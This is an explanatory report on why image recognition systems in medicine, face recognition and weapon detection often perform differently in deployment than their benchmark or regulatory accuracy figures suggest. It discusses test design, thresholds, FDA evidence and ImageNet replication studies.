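# The gap between expected and actual reliability of image recognition models in deployment

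## What image recognition systems do and how their reliability is measured

Image recognition is the use of software to identify what a picture shows. A hospital may use it to find blood clots in chest scans, a border agency to confirm travellers' identities from passport photographs, and a farmer to diagnose crop disease from phone pictures of leaves. Developers build these systems by fitting a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, to a large collection of example pictures, rather than by writing rules for what a clot or a face looks like. By the time a system is installed, an accuracy figure is usually available from a research paper, the seller or a regulator's file. In everyday use, the system often does worse than that figure led people to expect, and sometimes better. Measuring the difference takes care because "accurate" can mean several different things.

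### The tasks

In image classification, a model assigns a whole picture to one category from a fixed list. The best-known dataset for this task is ImageNet, a public collection of over 14 million hand-labelled images. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of how researchers test such models, describes its history. From 2010, an annual contest used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories, with fixed training and test images and a public leaderboard. A benchmark is a public set of labelled images with a scoring rule, and the one used in this contest became the field's standard.

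A model's score in the contest depends on how many guesses count. Each image had only one label, so a photograph of a strawberry and an apple might be labelled only "strawberry". *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the organisers therefore let a model submit up to five labels per image and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched. The stricter "top-1" measure counts only the first guess, so the same model has two accuracy figures.

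Because the list of labels is fixed, a model can surprise users when they show it something outside the list. Warden's *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects* describes a plant disease app that worked well on leaves but classified a computer keyboard as a damaged crop. The model had no way to answer "I don't know", because its training assumed that every picture would show something on the list. When Warden handed people a phone running an early ImageNet model, they pointed it at their own faces and got "oxygen mask" or "seat belt". The ImageNet contest had no label for people, but many of its photographs of masks and seat belts included faces. The model's test score was sound, but users expected the model to do a task that the test had not covered.

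An object detection system has to find every instance of an object and draw a box around each, so it can miss one pedestrian out of three or put a box in the wrong place. *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018) describes ImageNet's detection contest, which covered 200 categories.

Face recognition comes in two forms. Verification compares one face with one known face, as when a phone unlocks, and identification compares one face with a whole database (Route Fifty, *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*, 2018). NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests both. Grother, Micheals and Phillips, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, showed that verification is a watch-list search with only one person on the list. Both forms allow the same two errors. A false positive associates two different people, and a false negative fails to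 associate two pictures of the same person (NIST, *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, 2019).

An error rate for a search means little without the number of people enrolled. If two strangers' faces match once in 100,000 comparisons, false matches will be rare at a door, but a search of a million strangers' faces will produce ten on average. Error rates also depend on how the operator uses the system. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) distinguishes investigation, where the search always returns candidates for a person to examine, from identification, where it returns only candidates whose similarity score reaches a set threshold.

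### Training, testing and vision-language models

To build a classifier, developers collect pictures and have people label them. They set some aside as the test set and train the model on the rest. For each training picture, the model produces a score for each category. The training procedure compares these scores with the label and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. After many passes through the training pictures, the developers stop adjusting the model, run it on the test set and count how many pictures it classifies correctly.

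BriefCase-Triage, a typical commercial system from the Israeli company Aidoc, flags chest scans that may show a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, cleared it in 2024. According to Aidoc's summary for that clearance, the company trained the model on hand-tagged scans and tested it on 499 other cases from six US sites. Three senior radiologists decided which scans contained a clot. The model flagged 94.39% of the scans with a clot and correctly left unflagged 94.39% of those without one. The test excluded technically inadequate scans, such as those blurred by the patient's movement.

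A figure like this holds for pictures that resemble the test pictures. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, examined how researchers choose their test data. Of 98 computer vision papers that evaluated a model, 97 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and only 25 used any other kind. That choice is reasonable for a researcher comparing learning methods, but a hospital needs to know what will happen if it uses a particular model on its own patients. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that predicting this from the test score requires assuming that the test data represent the data in use well. External validation partly checks that assumption by testing the finished model on data from a place that supplied none of the training data.

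A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. The user sets the task by wording a question, so the model needs no fixed list of categories. According to Mosaic Clinical Technologies' press release *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*, the usual radiology tool looks for a single condition, while the company's own models draft observations on an entire exam.

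Free-text answers are harder to score, but a study can avoid the problem by requiring a yes or no. Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يفشل في امتحان قراءة صور الأشعة* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, describes one such study of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was by then no longer the company's newest model. Researchers showed it 396 wrist X-rays and asked whether each one showed a fracture. They dropped 26 images because the answers were inconclusive. On the remaining 370, the model found 87 of 170 fractures and wrongly reported fractures in 59 of the 200 images without one. It was right 61.6% of the time, or 57.6% if the 26 inconclusive answers count as failures, as a user would probably count them. The study is weak evidence about vision-language models as a class because it covered one version of one general-purpose model, one question and one body part.

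### The measures

An invented example introduces the remaining terms. A classifier checks 1,000 scans for clots, and 100 of the scans contain one. The clots are the targets, and the share of images that contain one, here 10%, is the prevalence. The model gives each scan a score between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The table below shows the model's results at three thresholds.

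| Threshold | Targets found | Targets missed | False alarms | Non-targets left alone | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 9 | 891 | 70% | 99% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 45 | 855 | 90% | 95% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 180 | 720 | 97% | 80% | 35% |

Sensitivity is the share of true targets that the system detects. At a threshold of 0.5, it detected 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-targets that it correctly leaves alone, here 855 of 900, or 95%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, here 90 of 135, or 67%. Sensitivity is calculated only from targets and specificity only from non-targets, but precision is calculated from both, so it falls as targets become rarer, even if the other two stay the same.

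Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 finds seven more clots but adds 135 false alarms. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 removes 36 false alarms but misses 20 more clots. The model is the same in every row, and which row is best depends on how serious a missed clot is compared with an unnecessary check. In face recognition, whoever installs the system chooses the threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) plots the false match rate against the threshold so that they can pick a setting that suits the application's security needs. It also warns that false match rates vary with ethnicity, age and sex, so a single threshold can give different groups different error rates. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a consortium's recommendations for validating image analysis, advises testers to fix one threshold for all classes and measures, because otherwise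 the results overestimate performance.

Plain accuracy, the share of all images that the system gets right, is the most familiar measure but the least informative one for rare targets. In the middle row, accuracy is 94.5%, but a system that never raised an alarm would score 90%. *Efficacy of an Automated Pulmonary Embolism (PE) Detection Algorithm* reports that a commercial clot detector was right on 90% of 193 chest scans but found only 9 of 22 clots. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been right on 89%. Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, told GCN (2018) that accuracy cannot be stated as a single percentage and that the standard practice is to plot two error rates against each other.

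Researchers who want a single measure that does not depend on a threshold often use the AUC, the area under the curve of sensitivity plotted against the false alarm rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random target scores above a random non-target, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table allows a rough estimate. Its 100 targets and 900 non-targets form 90,000 pairs, and its three thresholds divide the scores into four bands. The target is in the higher band in 84,510 pairs. In another 4,455, both are in the same band, and each of those pairs counts as half. Dividing the total by 90,000 gives an AUC of about 0.96.

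That figure applies equally to all three rows, so a buyer can't use it to predict whether the system will raise 79 alarms or 277. Yet threshold-free measures like this one were the most common kind in the vision papers that Hutchinson and colleagues read, appearing in 38 of the 98. A vision-language model that answers only yes or no has the opposite limitation, because its answers yield one sensitivity and one specificity, with no score for setting a different threshold.

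Scores are also easy to misread. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of images scored 0.8 are targets. Warden cautions that a classifier's raw scores are not probabilities in this sense, because they reflect how often each class appeared in the training set. An animal classifier trained on many penguin pictures will report some penguins in the Amazon jungle, and presumably all of those reports will be false.

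Whether an algorithm outperforms people can also depend on the measure. In *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*, Russo reports on a trial at Northwell Health, an American hospital network, where an Aidoc algorithm processed 3,856 brain scans without showing the radiologists its alerts. The algorithm found 84.6% of the aneurysms, while the radiologists found 71.8%. But 92.7% of the radiologists' positive findings were correct, compared with 78.2% of the algorithm's.

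### The reliability gap

Expected reliability is the performance users count on because of a test score, a seller's claim or a regulator's summary. Actual reliability is the performance measured on the pictures and people a system processes in deployment, where it runs on live inputs and its output affects decisions. The reliability gap is expected reliability minus actual reliability. Both must use the same measure, because subtracting an observed precision from a claimed AUC gives a meaningless number.

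The gap is positive when a system does worse than claimed and negative when it does better. Both can occur at once. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers two years of routine use of Aidoc's clot detector, on 30,678 scans in a health system with 17 facilities. The expected figures come from the product's 2022 clearance, available as Innolitics' *BriefCase*.

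| Measure | Expected | Actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94.9% | 86.8% | +8.1 points |
| Specificity | 94.0% | 99.1% | −5.1 points |

(The discussion in the paper gives the cleared specificity as 90.1%. That figure matches Aidoc's separate tool for clots on scans taken for other reasons, as Innolitics' copy of the other tool's file shows.)

So the detector missed more clots than its clearance suggested and raised far fewer false alarms. One possible explanation is a stricter threshold, which would produce this pattern, and the clearance file lists two additional operating points that trade sensitivity against specificity. Mansuri and colleagues also point to differences in patients and scanning protocols. They could not confirm that the hospitals ran the version that Aidoc had tested, and they call the comparison illustrative rather than like for like.

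Sensitivity can also rise while specificity falls. The review *The promise and limitations of artificial intelligence in CTPA-based pulmonary embolism detection* cites a different clot detector that had 96.1% sensitivity and 94.6% specificity in internal testing, and 98.4% sensitivity and 89.9% specificity in external validation.

Actual reliability is also an estimate, and it depends on which cases are counted. Mansuri and colleagues excluded almost a quarter of the eligible scans because the radiologist's report was undecided or described the image as poor. They judged the software against reports by radiologists who had already seen its alert, which they acknowledge probably inflates its measured sensitivity. The real shortfall may therefore exceed eight points. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, a hospital's tool found 21 of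 the 32 clots in the scans it analysed, or 65.6%. Three more patients had clots on scans that the hospital's system never sent to the tool, and counting them lowers sensitivity to 60%.

The gap has five parts, which are easiest to follow in the order in which they enter between the laboratory and the decision:

1. The test score may overstate performance even on pictures much like those in the test, and a drop on fresh test images itself splits into three terms.
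2. The pictures in use may differ systematically from those in training and testing, a difference known as distribution shift.
3. The model may rely on a shortcut, a feature such as a scanner mark that predicts the label in the training images but not in general.
4. The threshold turns scores into alarms, and a setting that suited the test may suit the workplace badly, above all where targets are rare.
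5. The people who receive the output may trust it too much, or ignore it after too many false alarms.

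## How old image recognition is and how much testing it has had

Image recognition research is more than sixty years old, and researchers routinely score models on benchmarks, although the reliability gap is often attributed to the technology being young and little tested. People have only recently begun using these models in decisions with serious consequences, and researchers still rarely test them under working conditions.

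### From the first programs to wide use

In 1963 Lawrence Roberts, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program that worked out the three-dimensional shapes of blocks from photographs. Three years later, Seymour Papert proposed that a group of MIT students build a large part of a visual system over one summer, which turned out to be far too optimistic. Woodrow Bledsoe was working on face recognition in the same years, but a person had to mark features such as the eyes and mouth by hand before the computer could compare two faces.

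Reading handwriting was one of the first large commercial uses of image recognition. In the 1990s, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained neural networks, the same broad kind of model that dominates today, to read digits. Banks used these networks to process millions of cheques a day. The task suited the technology because there are only ten digits, they appear in a predictable place, and the system could pass a doubtful cheque to a clerk.

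In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a face detector that could run on live video on an ordinary computer, though it didn't identify whose faces it found. Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet in 2009, and in 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest. Its five guesses left out the correct label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years, and companies put them into photo libraries, driver assistance and phone locks. Vision-language models reached the general public in 2023, when OpenAI let ChatGPT users upload pictures.

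Image recognition has a similar history in medicine. As early as 1995, the FDA approved a semi-automated system that used neural networks to read cervical smear slides. But according to the counts in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, such devices remained rare for two decades.

| Period | AI devices the FDA authorised | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
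| 1995–2015 | 42 | 2 |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 48 |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 135 |
| 2023–2025 | 792 | 264 |

About 97% of the 1,430 devices date from 2016 or later, and more than half from the last three years. Some analyse heart signals or other data instead of pictures, but more than three quarters are for radiology. Medicine has therefore only recently begun using image recognition in consequential decisions, although the research is old.

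The field's age is also a poor guide to how well anyone understands a particular product. Banks learned a great deal about cheque readers in the 1990s, but little of it applies to a model that drafts a radiology report. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, calls computer vision based on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) "still a relatively new area of research". That is fair if the count starts in 2012, after which deep learning became the dominant method. As evidence, she cites basic weaknesses that researchers had only recently found. In one experiment, four black and white stickers on a stop sign made a model read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign.

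### Six kinds of test

How much testing image recognition has had depends on what counts as a test. The kinds of test in the table overlap, because most external validations also use stored images.

| Kind of test | What the testers do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Score a model on a public set of labelled images | Whether a user's own images resemble the benchmark |
| Retrospective study | Run the model on stored images from past cases | How it copes with live inputs, and how people respond to its output |
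| External validation | Run the finished model on data from a new place | Whether the next place resembles this one |
| Prospective study | Plan the test first, then collect new cases | Whether using the model improves the final outcome |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which cases people handle with the model's help | Whether the result holds for later versions and other places |
| Monitoring after release | Track errors and complaints during routine use | Errors that nobody notices or reports |

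Image recognition models are often tested on benchmarks, but many of the evaluations lack basic statistical checks. Hutchinson and colleagues sampled 100 computer vision papers from conferences in 2019 to 2021, and 98 of them evaluated a model. Only 16 of the 98 reported any error bars, and only 7 checked whether a difference between models was larger than chance would produce. Readers of the other papers can't always tell whether a model improved or scored higher by chance. All 7 papers came from a medical imaging conference, and none of the 73 papers from the general vision conference made this check. Phrases like "significantly better" were still fairly common across the whole sample.

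External validations are less common, but there are enough to review. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026) cites a 2022 review of 86 deep learning algorithms in radiology, 70 of which did worse on external data than on internal data.

### What the US device files contain

The best counts of the other kinds of test come from US medical devices, because the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions. Mansuri and colleagues, who studied the clot detector discussed in the previous section, report that 97% of cleared radiology AI devices came through a route called 510(k), 29% had any clinical testing, 5% underwent prospective testing and fewer than 2% had support from randomised trials. They credit these figures to Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*.

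That review contains three of the four figures. Sivakumar and colleagues counted 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2024, and the 97% refers to all of them, not only the 723 for radiology. The testing figures cover the 717 radiology devices that had a summary on file. Of these, 33 had prospective testing, 208 had clinical testing, and 15 had both. Only 56, or 8%, had a test that involved a human operator, although doctors use most such devices as an aid.

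The review gives no figure for randomised trials. The "fewer than 2%" figure probably comes from *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Lin, Jain and colleagues, which Mansuri and colleagues also cite. Lin, Jain and colleagues read the summaries of 691 devices from all specialties and found randomised trial data for six. That is 1.6% of the 368 devices whose summaries stated a study design and 0.9% of all 691, so the figure is correct for either group.

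All of these figures count only what the public summaries mention. Nearly half of the summaries that Lin and colleagues read gave no study design, and a company may have run a better study than its summary describes. The radiology total also includes a lot of software that does no image recognition, because the most common product categories cover general image management and processing. *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* is more relevant because it covers only devices used for triage, detection or diagnosis. It looks at approvals in the US and Japan. Of the 45 US devices, 42 had evidence from previously collected data and 3 (6.7%) had evidence from a prospective study, which is similar to the broader counts.

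The 510(k) route explains some of this. The manufacturer chooses a similar device already legally on the market, called a predicate, and shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. Only 22 of the 950 devices took the FDA's De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and only 4 took premarket approval, a stricter route for high-risk devices.

Devices can be tested before 510(k) clearance, as Aidoc's clot detector was on 499 stored scans. But the law does not require independent clinical evidence for each new device, and the predicate may itself have entered the market by comparison with something older. Lin and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate along such a chain. They add that a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace back to devices without AI. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based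 medical devices*, a review of these chains, found that the task of the AI often changed from one device to the next, especially in radiology. An earlier device in the chain may therefore have done a different task from the new detector, which would make its safety record weak evidence about the new detector.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. The search found trials for 34 devices. The main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health for 28 of these, and something patients would feel directly, such as survival or serious illness, for only 3. Companies sponsored the trials for 32 of the 34. The search found trials for 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices.

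That title overstates what the search could establish. The team took trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages, so the 34 would usually not include a trial that a hospital began after clearance. They also did not search systematically for unregistered studies, which probably explains most of the difference between their 3 radiology devices and the 33 with prospective testing that Sivakumar and colleagues found. Randomised trials exist in radiology, most notably of software that reads mammograms. Abulibdeh and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no comparison group of devices without AI. The 510(k) route is just as open to those devices, so trials may be scarce for medical devices in general.

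Trials are scarce because they are slow and expensive, and because a company can sell a cleared device without one. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that developers update their software so often that the tested version may be obsolete by the time a trial ends. That makes even a good trial less useful to later buyers.

Monitoring after release covers every device in principle, but it was not designed to measure accuracy. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports in the FDA's database, for 36 of their 691 devices. Of these, 458 described malfunctions, 30 injuries and one a death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices a total of 113 times. Most of the listed reasons have nothing to do with recognising images, such as low battery life, a noisy scanner and scans that appeared back to front. The closest is a recall for low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls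 of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* points out that the FDA's list includes implants and other hardware as well as software, which makes this mix less surprising.

A low number of reports is weak evidence of accuracy. If a clot detector and the radiologist both miss a clot, nobody knows there is anything to report. If the radiologist finds a clot that the detector missed, the patient comes to no harm and the miss may seem too ordinary to report. To calculate sensitivity, someone has to check all the scans, including those the detector didn't flag, and the reporting system doesn't require anyone to do that.

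### Face recognition and weapon detection

NIST, a public body, has tested competing commercial face recognition products on the same images since 2000, and has accepted new submissions continuously since 2017. Medical imaging mostly lacks an equivalent. Developers send in finished software, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using large collections of official photographs that the developers never see. It publishes the error rates under each developer's name. Its 2019 study of how error rates differ by ethnicity, age and sex covered 189 algorithms and more than 18 million photographs.

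This arrangement removes several of the weaknesses described above. Developers can't tune their software to hidden pictures, and buyers can compare products on equal terms. The collections are also large enough to measure errors that occur once in many thousands of comparisons, which a test on a few hundred images can't do. Because NIST repeats the tests, its results provide a public record of how the technology has changed over two decades.

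The NIST test, however, uses stored photographs. In the table's terms, it is a very large retrospective external validation of an algorithm, which is only one part of a working system. The customer chooses the camera, lighting and threshold, and may be searching with a blurred still from a security video instead of a passport photograph. Participation is voluntary, and the version on sale may differ from the one NIST tested. A police force can learn from the NIST results which algorithms are good, but it still won't know its own error rate.

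Schools buying weapon detection products have much less evidence to judge them by. Some of these products apply object detection to security camera video and alert staff when the model classifies an object as a gun. No public body appears to run a programme like NIST's for them, testing each product on video its seller hasn't seen and publishing the results with the seller's name. Schools therefore rely mainly on the seller's figures, their own trials and news reports of failures.

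The other common product is a walk-through scanner. It uses electromagnetic sensors instead of pictures, so its record is not evidence about image recognition, but it shows that an outside check can come after a product is already in wide use. In November 2024, when many schools had already installed Evolv's scanner, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of overstating what the scanner could detect.

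Even a well-funded laboratory would find it difficult to field-test gun detection properly. Real guns are so rare in schools that a prospective study might run for years without encountering one. Testers would have to stage cases with actors carrying replicas, and the measured sensitivity would depend on how realistic the staging was. False alarms are much easier to study, since a normal school week would produce a usable count.

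### Comparisons with other engineering

Part of the reason for so many benchmark results and so few field tests is that researchers mostly want to compare learning methods, not to predict how one model will do in a particular workplace. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, someone who uses research results for that second purpose is relying on six assumptions, usually without noticing:

1. Only the direct consequences of using the model matter, not how the developers obtained their pictures or whether the public accepts the system.
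2. The model's answers are all that matters, so testers can ignore the people and equipment around it.
3. Once the model has given its answer, the content of the picture is irrelevant. A missed pedestrian on the pavement then counts the same as one crossing the road.
4. A single number can sum up the effects on everyone.
5. All mistakes are equally bad.
6. The test data represent the data in use.

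The sixth gets most of the attention, and a test on images from a new hospital does address it. But the same test may still rely on the other five. For instance, if its result is a single accuracy figure, it counts a missed clot and a false alarm as equal errors.

Hutchinson and colleagues contrast machine learning with software engineering, where testing is an established skill and a career. Writing test cases for even a medium-sized software project takes hundreds of person-hours. Engineers start from what users need, try to anticipate how the program could fail, and add cases as they learn more. Machine learning teams often devote only a small part of the development cycle to testing and rely on one fixed sample of data.

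Software engineers read their tests and often write them, but machine learning researchers are supposed to leave the test set unexamined, because they might adjust the model to it and inflate the score. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from incentives. Hiding the test set prevents cheating in a contest, but a developer who has to make a product work may have more to gain from studying its failures. A team can do both by keeping one hidden set for its published figure and a second, open collection of difficult cases for finding faults.

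Software engineering is not always as careful as this comparison implies. One of Cummings's examples is the Boeing 737, which had been flying for more than fifty years when the 737 MAX received new control software. In her account, people treated the aircraft as mature and did not test the software as a new component. On NASA's nine-level scale of technology readiness, where 9 means proven in actual operation, she rates the airframe 9 and the software 5 or 6. She argues that a system is only as mature as its least mature part. The same reasoning applies when a hospital's long-established scanning department installs a new detector.

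Cummings considers the step from level 6 to level 7 the most important. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a "relevant" environment. At level 7, it has worked in a realistic environment, in what US government auditors call its final form. Companies easily confuse the two. In military programmes that had claimed level 7 while still at level 6, the auditors found that 60% of cost growth came after production had begun. Cummings placed driverless cars at level 6 because they had performed well in demonstrations in Arizona and California but could not work reliably in rain, snow or low sun. That rating is out of date, since driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several US cities, but the distinction is still useful for image recognition in general. By her standard, a good result on stored scans with the poor-quality ones removed would be evidence of level 6 at most.

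Cummings doubts that more testing and more data would be enough. A driver who sees a stop sign half hidden by leaves fills in the rest from experience. She argues that machine learning models can't do this, because they rely on patterns in the pixels and have no expectations about the scene. If she is right, collecting more pictures of overgrown signs would fix that problem but not the next one. The argument may apply less to vision-language models, which also learn from text and came into wide use after her article. Field tests are needed to show whether these models fill in missing information reliably enough for safety-critical work, but few such tests exist.

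The EU's AI Act of 2024 will require providers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, maintain it throughout the system's life, and state the level and the metric used in the instructions for use. It sets no minimum percentages. The main duties were due to apply from August 2026, but according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes identifying people remotely by their faces, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, a group in which the 2024 Act placed medical devices.

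## Where the expected accuracy figure comes from

The EU's rules will require providers to state an accuracy level, but any such figure measures a model's performance on one set of images. People chose those images and decided which answers counted as correct, and their choices can change the score by more than ten points. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, because researchers have rebuilt and relabelled its test set and tried to classify the images themselves.

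### How a test score is made

ImageNet's creators searched the web, including the photo site Flickr, for pictures of each category. Many of the results showed something else, so the creators paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. A worker looked at a grid of candidates for one category, such as "throne", and clicked on those that showed it. Several workers saw each picture, and the creators kept it only if a convincing majority had selected it.

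This vote removes wrong labels, but it probably also removes pictures that are hard to recognise. For example, many workers won't click on a picture of a throne in a dark corner, even though the label is right. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) warn in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* that any quick consensus among annotators is likely to exclude hard examples. Product tests can leave out hard images too, as Aidoc's did with blurred scans.

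Developers usually pick the test pictures at random from those kept after the search and the vote, so they went through the same selection process as the training pictures.

Once a benchmark is public, many teams score their models on it for years. A team tries different settings, such as how quickly the model adjusts its parameters, and keeps those that score highest. Some settings score highest because they happen to suit these particular test pictures. If enough teams build on each other's choices, published scores could rise without the models getting any better at recognising new pictures. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it was the usual explanation when a model did worse on new pictures.

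### Rebuilding the test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for adaptive overfitting by using the original methods to make new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr photographs from around the same years as the originals, gave Mechanical Turk workers instructions that closely matched the original ones, and chose 10,000 pictures. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original, and the team chose 2,000 pictures from the larger collection that the original came from. They then ran models from about a decade of research on the old and new pictures.

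Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by about 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table gives examples, including AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

| Benchmark and model | Original pictures | New pictures | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
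| ImageNet, best model on the original pictures | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, an early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, best model on the original pictures | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |

The best ImageNet model's top-five accuracy, the share of images for which one of its five guesses is correct, fell from 96% to 90%. The winner of the 2013 contest had scored 89% on the same measure, so the drop equaled about five years of progress.

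The ranking of the models hardly changed, however. The best ImageNet model on the original pictures came third on the new ones, and AlexNet was 64th on both. A team that had used the old test set to choose between two models would nearly always have chosen the better one, but would have overestimated its accuracy.

Recht and colleagues summarised the ImageNet results with a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

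A model that scored 80% on the original pictures would get 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%, a loss of 11.4 points. A model that scored 60% would get 46.4%, a loss of 13.6 points. Better models lose less because the slope of the line is greater than 1 (its 95% confidence interval is 1.07 to 1.19). The effect was stronger on CIFAR-10, where the slope was 1.69. The line describes these models on these two sets of pictures, so a hospital can't use it to correct the claimed accuracy of a clot detector.

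### Three possible causes of the drop

Recht and colleagues split the drop in accuracy into three terms. They treated each test set as a sample from all the pictures that the same procedure could have produced.

| Term | Definition | What would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptivity gap | Accuracy on the original test set minus accuracy on the original population | Developers tuned their models to the original test pictures |
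| Distribution gap | Accuracy on the original population minus accuracy on the new population | The two procedures produced systematically different pictures |
| Generalization gap | Accuracy on the new population minus accuracy on the new test set | The new test set contains unusually hard pictures by chance |

The three terms add up to the whole drop because each population's accuracy is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. Nobody can measure accuracy on an entire population, so the researchers had to judge the size of each term indirectly.

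Chance was the easiest cause to rule out, because accuracy on ImageNet dropped by more than ten percentage points. With 10,000 pictures, a 95% confidence interval extends at most one percentage point either side of the measured accuracy, and a 99.99% interval extends at most two.

Later models lost the least accuracy on fresh pictures, which is evidence against adaptive overfitting. Adaptive overfitting should have made them lose the most, since their developers had built on more rounds of tuning with the same test pictures. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence would not reveal overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount.

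They therefore attributed the drop in accuracy to the distribution gap, and an experiment showed that the gap could be large enough to explain it. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test set from one pool of Flickr candidates. The versions differed in their pictures' selection frequency, which is the share of workers who select a picture for its category. The researchers measured an average selection frequency of 71% for the original ImageNet pictures.

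| How they chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original pictures' selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked all three sets by hand and removed wrongly labelled pictures. The choice of pictures alone still changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the difference between the worst and best networks they tested from the years after AlexNet. A seller could get a higher figure by choosing clearer pictures, without improving the model or mislabelling anything.

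Recht and colleagues also sketched how harder pictures could lower every score and leave the ranking alone. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model is right with probability Φ(s − τ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty and approaches 100% as skill pulls ahead. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy on the whole test set is

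Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A higher average difficulty μ lowers accuracy for every model, but a more skilled model still scores higher than a less skilled one. For example, an increase in μ that takes one model from 80% to 68.6% would take another from 60% to about 46%. The fitted line gives almost exactly the same figure.

The researchers offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Still, it suggests some caution about their argument against adaptive overfitting. If harder pictures are enough to push the slope above 1, a small amount of overfitting could be present even with a slope of 1.11.

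### A bias in the rebuilt ImageNet

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the new pictures were harder than the originals and that noise in the measurements had hidden this. Workers had selected the new pictures slightly more often, 73% of the time compared with 71%, which suggested that they were no harder.

About ten workers had voted on each picture, so its measured selection frequency depended partly on chance. Many of the Flickr candidates were poor examples of their category, so one with a high measured frequency was quite likely to be a mediocre picture that had received more votes than it usually would. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a vote years earlier, so one with the same measured frequency was more likely to be a good picture that had received fewer votes than usual. Matching Flickr candidates to ImageNet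 pictures by measured frequency therefore put weaker pictures into the new set.

Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. Suppose the coins in one pile always land heads, the coins in another are fair, and someone flips every coin ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times. Those flips can't distinguish it from a rigged coin, but another ten would almost certainly include at least one tail.

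They also calculated the size of the effect in a simplified model. If n workers vote on each picture, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set has the intended mix of pictures, and the rest has the same mix as the unfiltered candidates. Here α and β describe how selection frequencies vary among the candidates. The error shrinks as n grows, but no finite number of workers removes it. With ten workers and an illustrative value of 2 for both α and β, 10/14 of the new set, or about 71%, has the intended mix.

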